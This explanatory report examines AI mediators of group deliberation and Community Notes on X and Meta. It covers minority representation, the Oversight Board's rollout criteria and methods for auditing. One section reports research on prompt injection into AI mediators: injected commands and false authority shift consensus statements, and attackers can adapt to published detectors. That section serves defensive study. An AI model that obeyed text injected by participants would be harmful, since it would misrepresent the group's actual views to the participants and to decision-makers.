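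The seven models, all fairly small, were LLaMA 3.1 8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma E4B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano. The injected texts used five approaches: emotional appeals, false expert authority, invented statistics, direct commands, and claims that agreement was impossible. Some pushed for the proposal and others against it. The researchers kept only cases in which the original statement had matched the majority of the group, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

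| Original statement | Injected text pushed for support | Injected text pushed for opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 79.2% became supportive | 49.2% became opposed |
| Took the other side | 58.0% became supportive | 35.3% became opposed |

Ambiguous statements were the easiest to move in every model. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked best, while emotional appeals, false authority and invented statistics were less effective. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the main weakness is structural, because the models do not reliably separate what participants wrote from what the operator asked for. A filter that looks for manipulative rhetoric would therefore miss the most effective attacks.

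The effect of attacks also depended on their political direction. The researchers had a language model extract positions from 15 British parties' 2024 manifestos. In nearly every model, attacks were more effective when they pushed the statement towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence for parts of the United Kingdom. The reason is unclear, but the two groups of parties take positions on different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

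Divided groups are more vulnerable partly because replacing one opinion can change the majority. In a group with two supporters, two opponents and one undecided person, the study's majority rule gives an ambiguous result. If a supportive text replaces an opponent's opinion, three of the five texts are supportive, so an honest count would also change. The fairest comparison would replace the same opinion with an ordinary one on the attacker's side and count only the additional effect of the injection. Replacement explains less when the majority is large. If one opinion is replaced in a group that opposes a proposal by 5 to 0, four opponents remain, so a supportive statement would be a real failure.

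### What the defence fixes

The researchers built a three-layer defence and tested it on LLaMA 3.1 8B. The first layer is a language model that looks for injected instructions and replaces any text it flags with a marker. The second reduces each remaining opinion to a position (for, against or ambiguous) and a short list of reasons written by another model. The third uses reinforcement learning to train the mediator to count the positions and work out the majority before it writes.

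| Defence | Statements whose position was wrong after an attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

The detector flagged 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions, but removing the flagged texts eliminated less than a fifth of the errors. The model still had to find the majority among the remaining opinions, and LLaMA's statements missed it 63% of the time even without an attack. Training the model to count produced the largest gain, so the defence improves accuracy at least as much as security.

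Other methods worked less well. Training the model to prefer valid statements over injected ones, with added security measures, left the error rate at 46% to 47%. Giving a model a calculator for the count lowered it to 29.6%. The 2025 version of the study relied on preference training, which *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus* reported gave limited protection when the group's opinion was ambiguous.

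The full defence still fails about one time in five. Between 27% and 29% of statements that should have opposed a proposal became ambiguous. Under attacks that pushed for opposition, 21.1% of ambiguous statements became supportive. This is the reverse of what the attacker wanted, and it looks more like a counting error than a successful injection. The defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

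Gudiño-Rosero points out that an attacker can study any published detector and write attacks that evade it, so the 99.3% applies only to the attacks in the test. Those were all readable by people, and the study did not test injections that look like code. The summaries of people's reasons can lose nuance or contain invented points, and an attack may survive the summarising. The test also checked only which side a statement took, so a statement could pass and still leave out a minority's main argument.

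An operator who only wants to know which side has the majority can simply ask participants to tick a box, so that no text could change the count. But a mediator also has to combine people's reasons, and for that it would still depend on free text.

### Would the Habermas Machine fail in the same way?

The attack figures apply most directly to a tool that makes one call to a standard language model and publishes the answer. The Habermas Machine uses a larger model, fine-tuned to write statements that people endorse. Its training rewarded good statements based on sincere opinions and did not teach it to resist instructions, so it could be more or less vulnerable than the models tested.

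The machine's other steps should help, because it writes 16 drafts before each simulated election. If an injection captured each draft with a probability of 79.2% and the drafts failed independently, at least one draft would be unaffected about 98% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the same model writes all the drafts from the same text.

The prediction model also reads only one person's opinion at a time, so an injected instruction can corrupt the attacker's predicted ranking but not the other participants'. If at least one usable draft remains, the other four predicted rankings can still select it. The participants then rank the finalists themselves, and they would probably reject a statement that plainly contradicts what most of them wrote.

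Voting protects a group less well against a subtle slant. In an evenly divided group, a statement that leans slightly one way may seem reasonable to everyone, and if all four finalists lean the same way, the group has no neutral statement to choose. Nobody has published a test of injections against the complete procedure, including the human votes, so it is unknown how much voting protects a group.

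Dividing larger consultations into small tables would limit the damage. Gudiño-Rosero suggests writing local statements first and merging them afterwards, much like the scheme of 100 tables that Tessler and colleagues proposed for other reasons. Injected text would then reach the drafting model for one table of ten people instead of a model that reads all 1,000 opinions.

### What an operator can change

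An operator can alter the result without changing anyone's opinion, most easily by editing the prompt. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that the Habermas Machine's prompt could ask for areas of disagreement instead of a consensus.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, measured how much a prompt can change the statement a model writes. For each of ten discussions, they gave one model the same opinions with different instructions. One prompt asked for the position that most people would actively endorse, and another also asked the model to be specific. Two other language models rated the statements from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Asking for specifics raised the average from 1.8 to 3.9 in one model's ratings and from 1.4 to 2.9 in the other's.

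The judges disagreed about which statement represented the participants better. One preferred the specific statement in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87%. The experiment shows that a few words in a prompt can turn a general principle into something close to a policy proposal, but it doesn't show whether participants would feel better represented. It also shows how much an operator's choice of judge can affect a claim that a system is representative.

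The choice of model matters most when the model is a poor fit for the group. In the simulations by Chooi and colleagues, model-written compromises on abortion overrode far more of an all-conservative group than of a mixed one, as measured by critical epsilon. When the model knew only the topic, its critical epsilon on the environment rose from 0.009 for mixed voters to 0.084 for conservatives, worse than the 0.038 for a randomly chosen statement. But on healthcare it fell slightly, from 0.008 to 0.005.

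Those simulations show that an unsuitable model can produce worse common ground by accident, but they did not test how far an operator could skew the result on purpose. A dishonest operator could privately test several models and use the one whose drafts favor the outcome they want. Participants would see a normal vote among normal-looking statements.

Drawing the drafts from participants' own perspectives would reduce that freedom, and veto by consumption served both groups well in the simulations with such drafts. Chooi and colleagues also consider weighting each statement in proportion to how much voters value it, so that a group would need more members to block a statement that the population values highly. The operator would then no longer set the weights, but this method depends on knowing how strongly people feel, so it would again reward those who overstate their views.

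A successful vote does not show that an operator stayed neutral. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's results are consistent both with groups reasoning their way to common ground and with groups accepting a clever framing. An operator who trains a mediator to win endorsement has no reason to prefer reasoned agreement, and one who favours a particular outcome could look for a framing that makes it acceptable.

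### AI delegates

Some systems let AI agents take part on people's behalf. On Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, an agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text called its memory. It can then join discussions while the user is away, write opinions, propose consensus statements and rank everyone's proposals. Habermolt uses the Schulze rule to pick the winning statement. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

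This design removes two of the protections in the Habermas Machine. First, the Habermas Machine's prediction model keeps each person's opinion separate, whereas these agents can read all the opinions in a discussion and rank statements that other agents wrote. An injected instruction could therefore affect other people's rankings. Second, the platform can name a winner without a human vote. Users can also connect agents that they run themselves, so the operator does not control every model that reads or writes the text. Low and colleagues studied how faithfully the agents represented people, but their results do not measure resistance to attack.

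The agents already tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues compared opinions within each discussion on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those from outside agents averaged 0.747. Opinions written after an agent interviewed its user about the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

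Giving the agents more information about their users did not solve the problem. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like the other agents' (a correlation of 0.15), so the models' own default views may have filled in for the users'. According to *The Deliberative Deficit*, the opinions of simulated citizens in general also tend to shift towards the model's baseline during discussion. A platform could therefore record agreement among people who disagree, even if nobody tried to fabricate it.

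Users rarely correct their agents. Every week Habermolt emails each user one of their agent's recent actions to review, chosen by a model that looks for likely misrepresentation. Of 91 users whose platform-run agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, but a user who never looks would not notice a tampered memory or a captured ballot either. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future actions, and earlier opinions stay the same until the user revises each one.

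Specialised training may make delegates more faithful. In Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, delegates trained on earlier participants' critiques caused little or no loss of predicted approval among the people they replaced, while untrained delegates lowered it significantly. Another model predicted that approval, and no participant judged the delegates' work. Jarrett and colleagues built the delegates to simulate discussions and test rules in advance, and they do not advocate using them in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

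## Whose preferences count for less?

Some people's preferences carry little weight in these systems even when every participant is honest and the operator is neutral. On Community Notes, they are groups whose concerns don't match the main axis of disagreement and anyone whose view the other side won't accept. In AI mediation, they are people with rare opinions.

### A group with no side of its own

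Suppose a country has two main parties, and one in ten raters speaks a minority language. These speakers are split evenly between the parties. A villager posts, "The ministry shut our school because we teach in our own language." Someone proposes the note, "The school closed because parents there don't value education. Attendance was 61%," and links to the ministry's statistics. The attendance figure is correct, but the statistics don't explain it, and the rest of the note is prejudice.

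| "Helpful" ratings | Government supporters | Opposition supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority-language speakers | 40 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Minority-language speakers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Everyone | 80% | 80% |

Both parties' supporters rate the note alike, so its position is zero. Subtracting the overall mean and the raters' average generosity leaves 0.46 of unexplained support, and with 100 ratings the note scores 0.42. It passes even though all ten minority-language speakers rejected it, which lowered the score only from 0.50 to 0.42. If opinions stayed the same, these speakers would have to make up about 13% of the raters to keep the note off the post.

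The same arithmetic can block a note that would help the minority-language speakers. Suppose a rumour spreads that the school taught children to hate the rest of the country. All ten minority-language speakers find a correction helpful, but only 20 of the 45 other raters in each party do. Half of all raters approve, which leaves 0.16 of unexplained support, and more ratings in the same proportions would never raise the note to 0.40.

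A second axis for language would not automatically solve this. The score estimates the opinion of a rater at zero on every axis, so it depends on where zero falls. If the software placed minority-language speakers at −0.5 and everyone else at +0.5, the prejudiced note would score about 0.13. If it placed them at −0.9 and everyone else at +0.1, so that the average rater was at zero, the note would still score 0.42. To be protected, a small group would also need a separate condition, such as a minimum number of "helpful" ratings from its side of the new axis. This would give the group a veto, and every such veto reduces the number of notes that appear.

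The single axis doesn't have to be political. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that raters in some country might divide mainly over whether posts include memes, or over a football star. The algorithm would then learn that division and look for agreement across it, so it would not protect the country's liberals and conservatives from each other.

There is little evidence that this harms real minorities. A consortium of South Asian organisations gave the Board examples from India, where political divisions overlap with ethnicity, religion, language and caste. The Board could not tell how far these examples generalise, but considered the risk plausible enough for Meta to assess carefully. Some experts it consulted were less worried. They said the algorithm was meant to find limited areas of agreement, not to capture every division, and that such agreement can be useful even in a society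 divided in several ways.

### The Oversight Board's criteria for new countries

In November 2025, Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it took its notes programme abroad. The Board answered on 26 March 2026 with seven conditions.

| Condition in the country | Board's advice | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta proves that contributors' identities are safe | Ratings can reveal political opinions |
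| High-risk election | Do not launch before or during the vote if safeguards fall short | Misleading or late notes |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first | Networks can coordinate many accounts |
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not launch | Notes may encourage violence |
| Languages that Meta cannot yet support | Delay | Some groups cannot take part |
| Violent divisions that do not fit one axis | Use extreme caution and test in more familiar places first | Dominant groups may agree against a minority |
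| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out | Too narrow a pool of contributors |

The Board gave more weight to conditions in which notes could cause harm than to those in which notes would fail to prevent it. The prejudiced note about the school is an example of the first kind. In a war, such a note could lead to violence, and the people it targets may not have a safe or reliable internet connection to object to it.

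Missing notes also matter more in a crisis. The Board cited research on five high-profile accounts that spread false information on X during the riots after the 2024 Southport attack in Britain. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a community note. Meta told the Board that it had not worked out whether to adapt or suspend its own notes in a crisis.

The Board also considered the case for going ahead. In a repressive country, anonymous notes could let people challenge the official version of events, and where professional fact-checkers are scarce, notes may be the only correction readers get. The Board's advice relies heavily on studies of X because Meta gave it only confidential summary figures. It acknowledged that Meta's platforms differ from X in size, users and the way posts spread.

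In its reply, *Community Notes PAO*, last updated on 5 June 2026, Meta says it is "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation that it share its criteria every six months, with evidence of how it applied them to each country. Meta promised to update the Board on "any criteria we consider" and to discuss the format of its reports. It said the criteria "may include" a risk matrix and accepted that potential harms should weigh more heavily, but it did not commit to leaving out any kind of country.

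Three months later, Meta announced its tests in 16 Latin American countries. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded that the risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries, without saying which, and that they had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria. They gave Meta credit for testing before a full launch. Since the public sees no notes during the tests, a prejudiced note cannot yet reach many readers. But contributors are already taking part, and a government might identify them even if their notes are never published.

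### Smaller languages

Meta's notes programme launched in the United States in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Several groups told the Oversight Board that on X, raters are far less likely to rate notes in languages other than English, and X is far less likely to publish them. The Board did not give counts by language, so its opinion does not show how large the gap is. It suggested that the gap may come from the number of contributors, the available sources and the platform's investment in each language rather than from the method itself.

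X's scoring formula can widen such a gap wherever speakers of a smaller language share the main model with English speakers. X bases its penalty of nine ghost ratings on the average note, which has about 60 ratings. If notes in the smaller language typically get 15, a note with 0.6 of unexplained support per rating scores 0.38 and fails. If X calculated the penalty from that language's own average, it would add only about two ghost ratings, and the same note would score 0.52. But a few coordinated raters could also promote a poor note in that language more easily.

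A note in a minority language also needs raters who can read it. If most of the language's speakers lean towards one party, the note may never get four "helpful" ratings from the other side, however good it is. The translated word for "helpful" may also have a slightly different meaning, or people may use the button differently. The Board advised Meta to delay a launch until testing shows that people in each language understand the system.

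Readers can also miss corrections because of where they live. Mündges points out that notes approved by American contributors do not appear for users in other countries. Meta also discourages fact-checkers in those countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false post by an American publisher can therefore appear with a correction in Ohio but without one in Brazil.

### What a requirement of agreement leaves unsaid

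Even in the United States, with one main language and a political divide that fits the axis well, a group can fail to get a true note shown when the other party disputes the facts. Suppose 95% of the raters at −0.5 find a true note helpful. Under the main model, the note can appear only if at least 53% of the raters at +0.5 also find it helpful, no matter how many people rate it. If only 30% of them do, the score settles at about 0.29 and the note never appears. Readers who see the post without a note can't tell whether nobody disputed it or hundreds of raters split.

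NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, measured the result before the November 2026 midterm elections and announced that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about them. That figure is the percentage of posts without notes, not of claims. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts carried notes, which implies a sample of about 188. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims went unflagged, a failure rate of 85% by claim. Musk's account had spread at least four false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

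NewsGuard's percentage does not show whether notes were missing because raters rejected them or because nobody wrote any. Earlier samples separate these causes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections for which contributors had proposed accurate notes (Fortune, 2024). X did not display those notes on 209 of the posts (74%). The research institute ISD sampled 50 widely seen false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and another 50 about the gunman who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024.

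| Sample | Posts with a visible note | Posts without one for which someone had proposed a note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 elections | 26% | All |
| Hurricanes | 10% | Half |
| Trump shooting | Just over 20% | Almost 15% |

After the shooting, most of the unflagged posts had no proposed note, so the agreement requirement explains little of that failure. Faster note writers, including AI ones, could have helped. In the election sample, by contrast, corrections existed but raters did not agree on them. ISD also examined the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 elections with the most votes, which clearly had raters' attention. Its analysts judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of the 25. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and ISD each made their own judgments about which posts or notes were accurate, and some raters would dispute them.

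The requirement also affects which subjects get notes. ISD sorted about 27,000 published notes and found them split almost evenly between hard news, such as politics and public affairs, and softer subjects, such as entertainment. Most notes about conspiracy theories dealt with fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Fewer addressed more politically important theories, including the claims that elites are deliberately replacing white populations and that the 2020 election was stolen.

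Some political notes do get published, however. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the midterms. He classified them with a language model, and agreed with it on 90% of the notes he checked. About a quarter (1,669) were about American politics, and some corrected politicians, whom Meta's rules had previously protected from fact-checkers. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact checks. This shows that requiring agreement can let through opinions that both sides like, but because his data covers only published notes, it can't show how many accurate political corrections raters turned down.

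### Would unpopular notes be trusted?

The main defence of the requirement is that readers trust notes because people from both sides have approved them. ISD found wide trust in Community Notes across the political spectrum, even among some users whose own posts had been corrected. It warned that confidence in the programme could decline if notes appeared more often on contested subjects. A correction that one party's supporters regard as propaganda might persuade none of them and make them doubt later notes on other subjects, such as hurricanes.

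In a related defence, the Oversight Board said that low publication rates may reflect deliberately high standards. Some research suggests that the requirement keeps out partisan and badly sourced notes.

ISD's warning is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has tested it by publishing more contested notes and measuring trust afterwards. It also doesn't justify withholding every unpublished note. Many have favourable enough ratings but too few of them, and publishing those would probably reduce trust only slightly. The warning applies best to notes that many people have rated and one side rejects. For these, a platform has to choose between publishing an accurate note that part of the audience distrusts and publishing no note.

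Professional fact-checking could fill that gap because it does not depend on a vote. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested that Meta automatically approve certified fact-checkers' notes or give their ratings more weight. This would get contested corrections published, but it would also end the equal treatment of raters, which may be one reason people trust the notes. The Board's co-chairs preferred to keep the two programmes separate, and in September 2026 they urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking, partly because contributors often cite fact-checkers as sources.

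### Minority opinions in AI summaries

An AI mediator has no threshold that an unpopular opinion must pass, but it has to fit many opinions into a short text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured whose opinions remain in AI summaries. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated one summary on how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

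The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would judge a summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model they tried. They used the small model to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. Participants said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans, and software separately picked out opinions whose content was unusual for their side or topic.

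| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' own description | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap measures how much less well summaries represented minority opinions than other opinions. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so chance and group size do not explain the results. A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in representativeness between the best and worst of the 18 models.

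The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many who considered themselves a minority had written something common but uncertain, such as that they needed more data to judge the tariffs. Summaries may represent such answers poorly because the answers are vague. Unusual opinions, such as a claim that tariffs help people talk about race, are distinctive enough to include, but even a fair summary would give them less room than arguments that hundreds of people made. Part of the gap is therefore unavoidable, though the study did not measure how much. The scores also come from a model that predicts human judgement only moderately well.

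Adding opinions did not help much. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The study's test found no meaningful effect from the order of the opinions, although its introduction lists order bias among the models' faults. If a model did favour the first opinions it read, an early participant or an operator could exploit that.

Tessler and colleagues had more encouraging results with the Habermas Machine, whose statements on average gave minority opinions at least their proportional weight. The two findings are compatible because a minority in a group of five is one or two people, each of whom can write a critique, whereas a rare view among 1,000 opinions may belong to a handful of people whom nobody asks to check the draft summary. The studies also measured different things. Tessler and colleagues compared the wording of statements with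 that of opinions, while the summary study used predictions of how people would judge the text.

Dividing a large consultation into small tables would recreate the favourable conditions for only some minorities. Suppose 5% of 1,000 residents hold a view, and the organisers seat everyone at random at 100 tables of ten. About 60 tables would have nobody who holds it. At most of the others, one person out of ten would have to get the view into the table's statement, which would then go through two rounds of merging that the view would also have to survive.

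Older people's preferences may also count for less in the predicted rankings. The people whose ratings trained the Habermas Machine were reasonably representative of the United Kingdom, except that too few were over 65. Overall, the machine performed equally well with a representative sample, but Tessler and colleagues want separate tests for particular groups.

### Should a system aim at consensus at all?

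Critics of AI mediation think that a system built to maximise agreement misrepresents a divided public even when it counts everyone equally. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises their main concerns, which are that a shallow consensus can hide conflicts between values and that a polished statement loses the emotion and personal stories in people's contributions. Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object that this kind of technology replaces people's political agency with optimised text.

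The paper proposes a mediator with a different aim. Every draft would have to represent the major groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism and name the conflicts that remain unresolved. Software would then choose among the drafts with the formula

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the draft matches each group's contributions, and diversity does the same for minority groups. Erasure rises when the draft omits criticisms that participants marked as important. The four weights add up to 1. Two invented drafts show how much the weights matter.

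| | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure | Score with equal weights | Score with α = 0.85, others 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth draft | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Draft that names the conflict | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The draft that names the conflict wins easily under equal weights, but the smooth draft wins when endorsement gets nearly all the weight. The paper therefore proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before the discussion begins. Nobody has yet tested the design with real groups. The design also gives people a new reason to exaggerate, because a group can lower the score of every draft that omits its criticisms by marking many of them as important.

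Supporters of AI mediation point to the shortcomings of current practice. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, observe that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill. Shift workers, working parents and people who speak the language less well tend to stay away. Software can translate, help people put a view into words and summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues accept that AI summaries often under-represent minority views, a problem they call difficult. They argue that deliberation changes disagreement instead of suppressing it, as people learn one another's reasons and become more willing to accept results they did not want.

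Tessler and colleagues add that communicating privately with a mediator may help dissenters. Participants who don't interact directly feel less pressure to say what the group approves of, and the group doesn't have to know who holds which view. But they also miss the chance to build trust and empathy, which may matter when a community has to live with a decision.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would require people to ratify any final statement, and Enríquez and colleagues want language models kept away from formal decisions. They disagree mainly about what to compare an AI-written consensus with. It loses a great deal compared with an ideal discussion in which everyone can contest every phrase, but it may give a minority more influence than they had in a town hall that most of them never attended. No experiment has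 compared how a minority fares on the same question in a town hall and with an AI mediator.

Whether a single consensus statement is useful also depends on the purpose of the discussion. Negotiators who must sign one text need a statement they can all accept, and a list of their differences is only a step towards it. A council that wants to know what residents think before deciding learns little from a single statement, and may wrongly conclude that the residents have settled the matter. An operator can switch a mediator between seeking agreement and reporting differences by editing its prompt, so participants need to know which it is doing before they write anything.

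## How can outsiders audit these systems?

Outsiders can rerun most of the calculation behind X's Community Notes. They can check very little of Meta's version, and they can audit an AI mediator only if its operator kept the prompts, drafts and ballots and will share them.

### What an auditor can obtain

X publishes its scoring code, the text of every proposed note, each note's status history and, after about 48 hours, the ratings. Analysing this data takes one large server. Selvam and colleagues ran all their experiments in at most 100 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and a terabyte of memory.

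The data don't show auditors who controls an account, and they identify each annotated post by number, without its text. They also begin when someone submits a note, so they omit the posts that X's own AI writer considered and passed over. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict notes' scores from their text, and they mention in a footnote that outsiders who train models on this text breach X's developer terms. An independent team would need X's permission to repeat that part of the study, while attackers, who are already breaking X's rules, have little reason to obey this one.

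Meta promised the Oversight Board data that would include ratings, status histories and requests for notes, but by March 2026 it had given the Board only confidential summary figures. In June, Meta told the Board it would look for ways to share more details but did not specify a data release. On 9 September, Meta wrote that it was still "working on how we can best share this information". By then the public could look up published notes, but Meta did not offer ratings or rejected notes for download.

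Even the list of published notes is incomplete. Meta's contributors can delete their own notes, and when someone leaves the programme, their notes disappear and Meta permanently deletes them after 30 days. An auditor has to save copies regularly, because a collection made months later will miss some notes that readers saw.

Meta's scoring is also harder to study than its basis in X's algorithm suggests. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), submitted to the Oversight Board, the system now combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into one score, so measurements of X's 0.40 threshold may not apply to it. In a public comment to the Board, DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) suspected that Meta gives consensus less weight than X does, but they had only a basic explanation of the algorithm to go on.

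An auditor also needs a standard to test against. Mündges points out that Meta has not said what publication rate or speed would count as success in its Latin American tests, or how much evidence of coordinated rating would make it step in.

Access to AI mediators varies by project. Google DeepMind has released code for the Habermas Machine and data from its experiments, but not the two models it trained. The code follows the same steps with general-purpose models, so outsiders can study the procedure but cannot reproduce the original drafts.

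| System | Code and prompts | Texts | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community Notes on X | Scoring code | All proposed notes | All ratings, about 48 hours late |
| Community Notes on Meta | General description only | Published notes | None |
| Polis | Open-source code | Comments, if the organiser releases them | Votes, if the organiser releases them |
| Habermas Machine experiments | Code and prompts, without the trained models | Opinions, critiques and statements | Participants' ratings and rankings |

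### Auditing a ranking system

Outsiders can start an audit of Community Notes by running X's code on the public ratings and comparing the results with the statuses that X displayed. The comparison works best for notes more than two weeks old, whose statuses no longer change. Matching results show that X applied the rule it published, but not that the ratings were sincere or that X released all of them. Volunteers could partly test for omissions by logging their own ratings and looking for them in the data.

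Researchers often write a simplified scorer of their own, which is easier to modify but matches X less closely. Laprevotte reports two versions.

| Version of the rebuilt main model | Notes X's main model published that the rebuild also passes | Notes the rebuild passes that X's main model published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted without population-sampled ratings | 59.7% | 55% |
| Fitted on all ratings | 77.8% | 67.3% |

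The rebuild leaves out several of X's filters, including those for problem tags and careless raters. X had published 88% of the notes that the first version passed, counting notes published by X's other scorers as well as its main model. Mismatches this large could easily hide a modest tilt in X's favour.

A better test is whether the mismatches favour anyone. Suppose a rebuild fails to reproduce 22% of the published notes by independent writers and 35% of those by X's own AI writer. That would justify a closer look, but it would not prove favouritism, because the AI writer's notes may have fewer ratings or may more often be published by the Gaussian scorer. The auditor would have to compare notes that have similar numbers of ratings and were published by the same scorer.

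Auditors can next remove suspect or very active raters, rerun the scorer and see which notes change status. The result means little without a comparison, since removing almost any group of raters changes something. Suppose leaving out five suspect accounts changes the status of 12 notes. The auditor should repeatedly remove five other accounts, chosen at random from raters who were equally active on the same posts and held similar positions. The suspects had unusual influence if these removals usually change about three notes, but not if they usually change about 11. Neither result shows whether the five accounts colluded or had a single owner.

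An auditor can count how many added ratings it would take to publish an unpublished note or remove a published one. For unpublished notes, this count is the manipulation resistance score. The auditor can use these counts to find fragile notes, such as a published correction on an election post that two hostile ratings would remove, but they do not show that anyone has exploited those notes.

This count depends partly on how the scorer is rebuilt. Selvam and colleagues explain that a scorer whose penalties depend on each note's own number of ratings understates how many ratings it takes to flip notes with few ratings and overstates it for notes with many. For example, if unexplained support averages 0.46 per rating on two notes, such a scorer gives both a score of 0.40, but X's formula gives 0.29 to the one with 15 ratings and 0.44 to the one with 180. The simplified scorer would therefore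 treat the first note as ready for publication, although its score under X's formula is well short of the threshold.

X labels population-sampled ratings in its data, so an auditor can leave them out when fitting the model and then use them as a partly independent check on quality. Laprevotte did this for notes with at least three such ratings, comparing his precedent rule with a loosened version of the Gaussian scorer. His results show how easily this check can mislead. Of the sampled ratings on notes that the precedent rule added, 91.0% were "helpful", compared with 87.5% for the Gaussian scorer. But among notes that only one of the two rules added, the Gaussian scorer's share was higher by about two percentage points. The precedent rule had the higher overall share because few of the notes that only it added had enough sampled ratings to grade, so notes that both rules added made up 77%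 of its graded notes but only 39% of the Gaussian scorer's.

Outsiders cannot see how X chooses whom to ask for these ratings, but they can test whether the people it asked have roughly the same spread of positions as other active raters.

Finally, the auditor can break the results down by language and topic. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) ran language detection on the notes from the programme's first four years and released a curated dataset and code. Suppose X publishes 10% of the notes in one language and 4% in another. If, in each language, it publishes 24% of the notes that have at least 30 ratings, the gap comes mainly from a shortage of ratings in the second language. If the gap remains among notes with at least 30 ratings, the auditor should look at how raters in the second language divide and whether the model's axis fits them. A breakdown of proposed notes will still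 miss false posts for which nobody wrote a note.

### Auditing an AI mediator

An election among drafts always gives the same result for the same rankings, so anyone with the rankings can recompute it. But drafting involves chance, so the same opinions can produce different statements. An auditor therefore has to run the model many times, with the operator's exact prompt and model version, to see how much the results vary.

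In a hypothetical example, ten residents discuss whether to close the high street to cars, with six in favour and four against. The mediator's winning statement recommends closure, with deliveries allowed in the early morning. The auditor runs the drafting step 100 times for each of five versions of the input.

| Change to the input | Drafts recommending closure, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70 |
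| Opinions shuffled before each run | 68 |
| Opponents' opinions always first | 45 |
| One opponent's opinion removed | 78 |
| One opponent's opinion reworded to sound angrier | 52 |

With 100 runs each, chance can produce differences of up to about 13 drafts, so shuffling the opinions and removing one opponent had no clear effect. Putting the opponents first did have a clear effect, which is a fault because the order should not matter. The angrier wording also shifted the drafts, although the resident's position was the same, so people can influence them by overstating their views. A change after removing an opinion would be harder to judge, since the group would then be different.

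The auditor then privately asks each resident to rate the winning statement out of 10. The six supporters give it 9 and the four opponents give it 2, for an average of 6.2. A rival draft proposing a six-month trial gets 6 from everyone. The winning statement has the higher average, but four of the ten residents reject it. Each resident should also say whether the statement is a fair summary of the discussion.

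General-purpose language models predict people's judgements of summaries badly, so they are a poor substitute for asking people. The specially trained model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did better and took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, compared with more than 8 seconds for most general-purpose models. At those speeds, predicting 1,000 participants' judgements of 50 drafts would take about 25 minutes instead of more than four days. But when the trained model ranked five AI summarisers, its order matched people's exactly on how informative the summaries were and less closely on how well they represented individuals (a rank correlation of 0.60). An auditor could use such a model to choose which drafts to test with participants.

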